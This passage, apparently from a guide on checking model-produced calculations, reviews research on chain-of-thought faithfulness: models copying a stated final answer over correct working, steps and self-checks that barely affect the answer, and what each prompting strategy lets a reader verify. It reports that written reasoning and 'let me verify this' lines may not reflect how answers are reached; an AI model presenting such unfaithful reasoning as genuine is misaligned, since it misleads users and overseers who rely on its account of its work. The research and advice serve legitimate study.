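On easy problems, a model can ignore a changed number in its steps, so a solution can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites earlier cases of the same kind. This does not prove that the model makes no use of its steps, because the question still contained the original numbers and the model could read them again. On harder problems, the model depends more on what it has written, so an error is more likely to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not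 Interpretability* likewise reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task.

#### The last line of a solution

Some experiments damage a finished solution and then ask the model for the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) showed that these experiments partly measure where the solution states its answer. When Garcia put errors into the last third of GSM8K solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 97% to 21%. Without the closing line that stated the answer, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the model had mostly been copying that line.

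Garcia also put a wrong final line under correct working. Models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always gave that wrong answer, while Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B about 1%. Jia and Mu's test mostly avoids this problem because they deleted everything after the altered step.

When small models wrote their own solutions, however, the answer was already fixed early on in fewer than 5% of cases, so they seem to have used their steps as they wrote them. The effect of the last line may still matter in self-refinement, where the model rereads a draft that already states an answer. A small model might keep that answer even if the working above it leads to a different one.

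#### Steps with almost no effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step in long mathematical solutions. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed. The score for a step is the average size of the two shifts:

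score = ½ × (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps changed|)

In an example with invented probabilities, changing the step 0.024 × 427 = 10.248 lowers the probability of the answer 137.248 from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 30% when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

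On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of the model's own work. One model kept most of its accuracy when it answered again with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed from its solutions.

A low score does not mean that a step is false. A long solution often states the same value several times, so changing one copy has little effect. As Garcia found, a later line that states the answer can also outweigh everything before it. The result for self-checks is more troubling, because a sentence such as "let me verify this" may have had no influence on the answer.

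### When does faithfulness matter to someone checking a calculation?

A reader can verify the result of a calculation without knowing how the model reached it. If the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic are right, an answer of 137.248 is right, even if the model had determined that number before it wrote the first line of its working.

Faithfulness matters more for steps that involve judgement. The HEART score gives points for how suspicious a patient's account of chest pain sounds, which no formula can determine. The model might choose the points first and find reasons afterwards, and the reader would have trouble telling. Faithfulness also matters when someone is trying to improve a prompt, because they could fix a written step that did not cause the wrong answer.

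### What each strategy gives a reader to check

A direct answer is only a number. Since 135.432 looks as plausible as 137.248, the reader has to redo the whole calculation.

Chain of thought shows the factor of 0.016, so a reader can compare it with the published 0.024. The reader can check the arithmetic with a calculator in seconds. Checking the inputs takes longest, because the reader has to find them in the note, but a prompt can shorten this by asking the model to quote the sentence that contains each value. If a reasoning model's chain of thought is hidden, the reader sees only the working in the reply, which the model writes after it has finished reasoning. The reader can check this working in the same way, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached the answer.

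A worked example gives replies a familiar layout, so a user who has checked the example against a published source can quickly see whether each reply uses the same formula. An error in the example is dangerous because every reply can repeat it, and the agreement between replies then looks like confirmation. Replies may also copy numbers from the example that don't belong in the new problem.

With retrieved examples, the model may be following a different set of solved problems each time, and the reader usually does not see them. The steps can then look tidy but use the rule for a different score from the one asked for. Displaying the retrieved examples would make this error easier to spot, though it would give the reader more to read.

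Self-refinement adds a critique that may be wrong, so a finding of "no error" is weak evidence that the steps were right. The critique can still help the reader find a doubtful value, but the reader has to check the whole final version, including whether the revision dropped any inputs.
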